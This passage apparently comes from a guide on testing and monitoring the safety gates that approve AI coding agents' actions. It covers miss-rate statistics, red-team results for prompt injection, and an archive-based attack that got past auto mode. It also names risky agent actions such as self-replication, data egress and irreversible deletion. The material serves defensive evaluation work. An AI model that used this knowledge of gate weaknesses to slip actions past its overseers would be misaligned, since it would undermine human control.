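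People seem to examine whole plans more closely than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans and 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the owner of the database is more likely to notice the contractor in a list of six steps than in the fiftieth request of the afternoon.

### Testing the gate

An overall miss rate can hide a weakness in one effect class, as OpenAI's results for deletions suggest. The owner should build a separate set of test cases for each class. Every dangerous case should have a harmless counterpart that differs only in the fact that matters:

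| Effect class | The gate should refuse | The gate should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Deleting the old table when the copy has truncated names | Deleting it when every row matches a tested backup |
| Egress | Copying the data to a stranger's storage at the same cloud provider | Copying it to the company's own storage there |
| Resource acquisition | A small order that takes the total over $5,000 | The same order when the total stays below $5,000 |
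| Self-replication | Starting the agent's program on a new server | Starting the approved copying tool there |

A checker that refuses every deletion would score perfectly on the left-hand column, and the right-hand column would expose it.

Someone also has to decide the correct answer for each case, and should do so without seeing the checker's verdict. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of written security instructions. Two people then labelled a sample of 180 instructions without seeing the classifier's labels or each other's, and their labels supported a much lower figure. If they had started from the classifier's labels, they might have repeated its mistakes.

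After a fix, a gate needs to be tested on new cases, because it may have learned to recognise only the old ones. Apollo Research included new attacks when it retested auto mode by inserting attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The miss rate across old and new attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure partly reflects attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the fix. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it would previously have missed, which is better evidence that the fix worked.

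Tests should also keep the old cases, because a fix can cause new misses, as this one did.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) identifies several difficult judgements that could supply further cases. One is whether a checker should block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early stops more harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent the harm. Another is what counts as informed authorisation during a task that lasts for days. Apollo expects to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new version of the checker, or when AI models become more dangerous.

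Even a small change to a checker's instructions can be a reason to retest it. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026) quotes a release note from 13 July 2026 in which OpenAI reported that it had restored the previous version of Codex's reviewer because a prompt change had made the reviewer worse. OpenAI could do this quickly because it still had the old version, so a checker's owner should also keep the previous version.

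### How much a test result proves

A miss rate from a small test is uncertain. Let n be the number of cases, p the share the gate missed and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Wilson formula, a standard method in statistics, gives the range of true miss rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 overeager actions corresponds to about nine misses. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the range is roughly 9% to 30%, so in the example with 10 dangerous calls, the gate could miss about one to three. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the range is narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%. But the formula accounts only for sampling error, so a precise estimate of the miss rate on synthetic leaks could still be a poor estimate of the rate on real ones.

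A result of zero needs similar care. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could take control of its agents. The testers tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, using Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

If a gate's true miss rate is q, the chance of no misses in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. A perfect score is reasonably compatible with miss rates up to the q that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.4% for 720 attempts and about 4% for 72.

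Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If every attempt at a given scenario had the same outcome, the 720 attempts would provide no more evidence than 72. The actual evidence is equivalent to somewhere between 72 and 720 independent attempts. The 42 successes in the Codex result (5.83% of 720) could also have come from as few as five scenarios.

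The zero also doesn't show how much auto mode contributed, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with every permission check switched off. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) similarly concludes that 288 runs with a different guard cannot measure whether that guard works, because Claude Opus 5.5 never proposed a harmful action in any of them. To test a gate, an owner has to send it dangerous actions directly or use a planner that proposes some.

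The Trajectory Labs testers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80% of the time. The attack tricked Claude Code into unpacking an archive and then running ordinary-looking code that loaded a malicious file from it. A gate can therefore score perfectly on a fixed set of attacks and still fail often against a new method.

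An owner can also use the formula for zero misses to work out how many cases to prepare. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent dangerous cases with no misses. Showing this separately for each of the four effect classes would take about 1,200 cases, which may be too many for a small company. This is another reason to use fixed rules where possible. The owner can work out what a spending limit will do from its definition, and needs tests mainly to find faults in the software that enforces it.

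### Signs that a gate is failing

A gate that passed its tests can still get worse in use, as people add exceptions and the company replaces its models. Trębacz and colleagues monitor how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or refuses, how long reviews take, how often users overrule them, and which commands the reviewer flags most. OpenAI also records user requests, tool results, and the network connections its proxy allowed or blocked, so its security staff can work out why an agent did something unusual.

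| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A planted dangerous action passes | The checker missed it, or the action went around the gate | Stop allowing that kind of action until someone finds the cause |
| Refusals rise sharply after an update | The update made the checker worse | Restore the previous version and retest |
| Refusals stop completely | The agent has improved, or its actions no longer reach the gate | Send a planted action through |
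| More and more actions skip the check | Users have added broad exceptions | Remove them and find out which refusals annoyed people |
| The gate keeps refusing the same destination | The checker lacks a fact about the company's systems | Have a person confirm the destination, then list it |
| People approve almost everything within seconds | They have stopped reading | Send them fewer requests |

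A planted action can be harmless. Anthropic's study changed only the text that testers read, so the dangerous command never ran, even when a tester approved it. An owner can test the company's reviewers in the same way, or test the gate with a command to delete a table of made-up customers.

Before the move, the owner should decide what would make the company stop relying on the gate, because it is tempting to excuse a failure once the work is half finished. The reasons would be a real dangerous action that got through, an untested new planner or checker, a gap in the records, or a test result whose upper limit on the miss rate is higher than the company can accept. With nine misses in 52, for example, the upper limit is 30%, which would be far too high for deleting the only copy of anything.

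The move can continue even if the owner loses confidence in one part of the gate. If the checks on deletion fail, the owner can withdraw the agent's permission to delete and let it keep renting servers and copying data within its limits. The old table would stay in place until an administrator tested the backup and deleted the table by hand.
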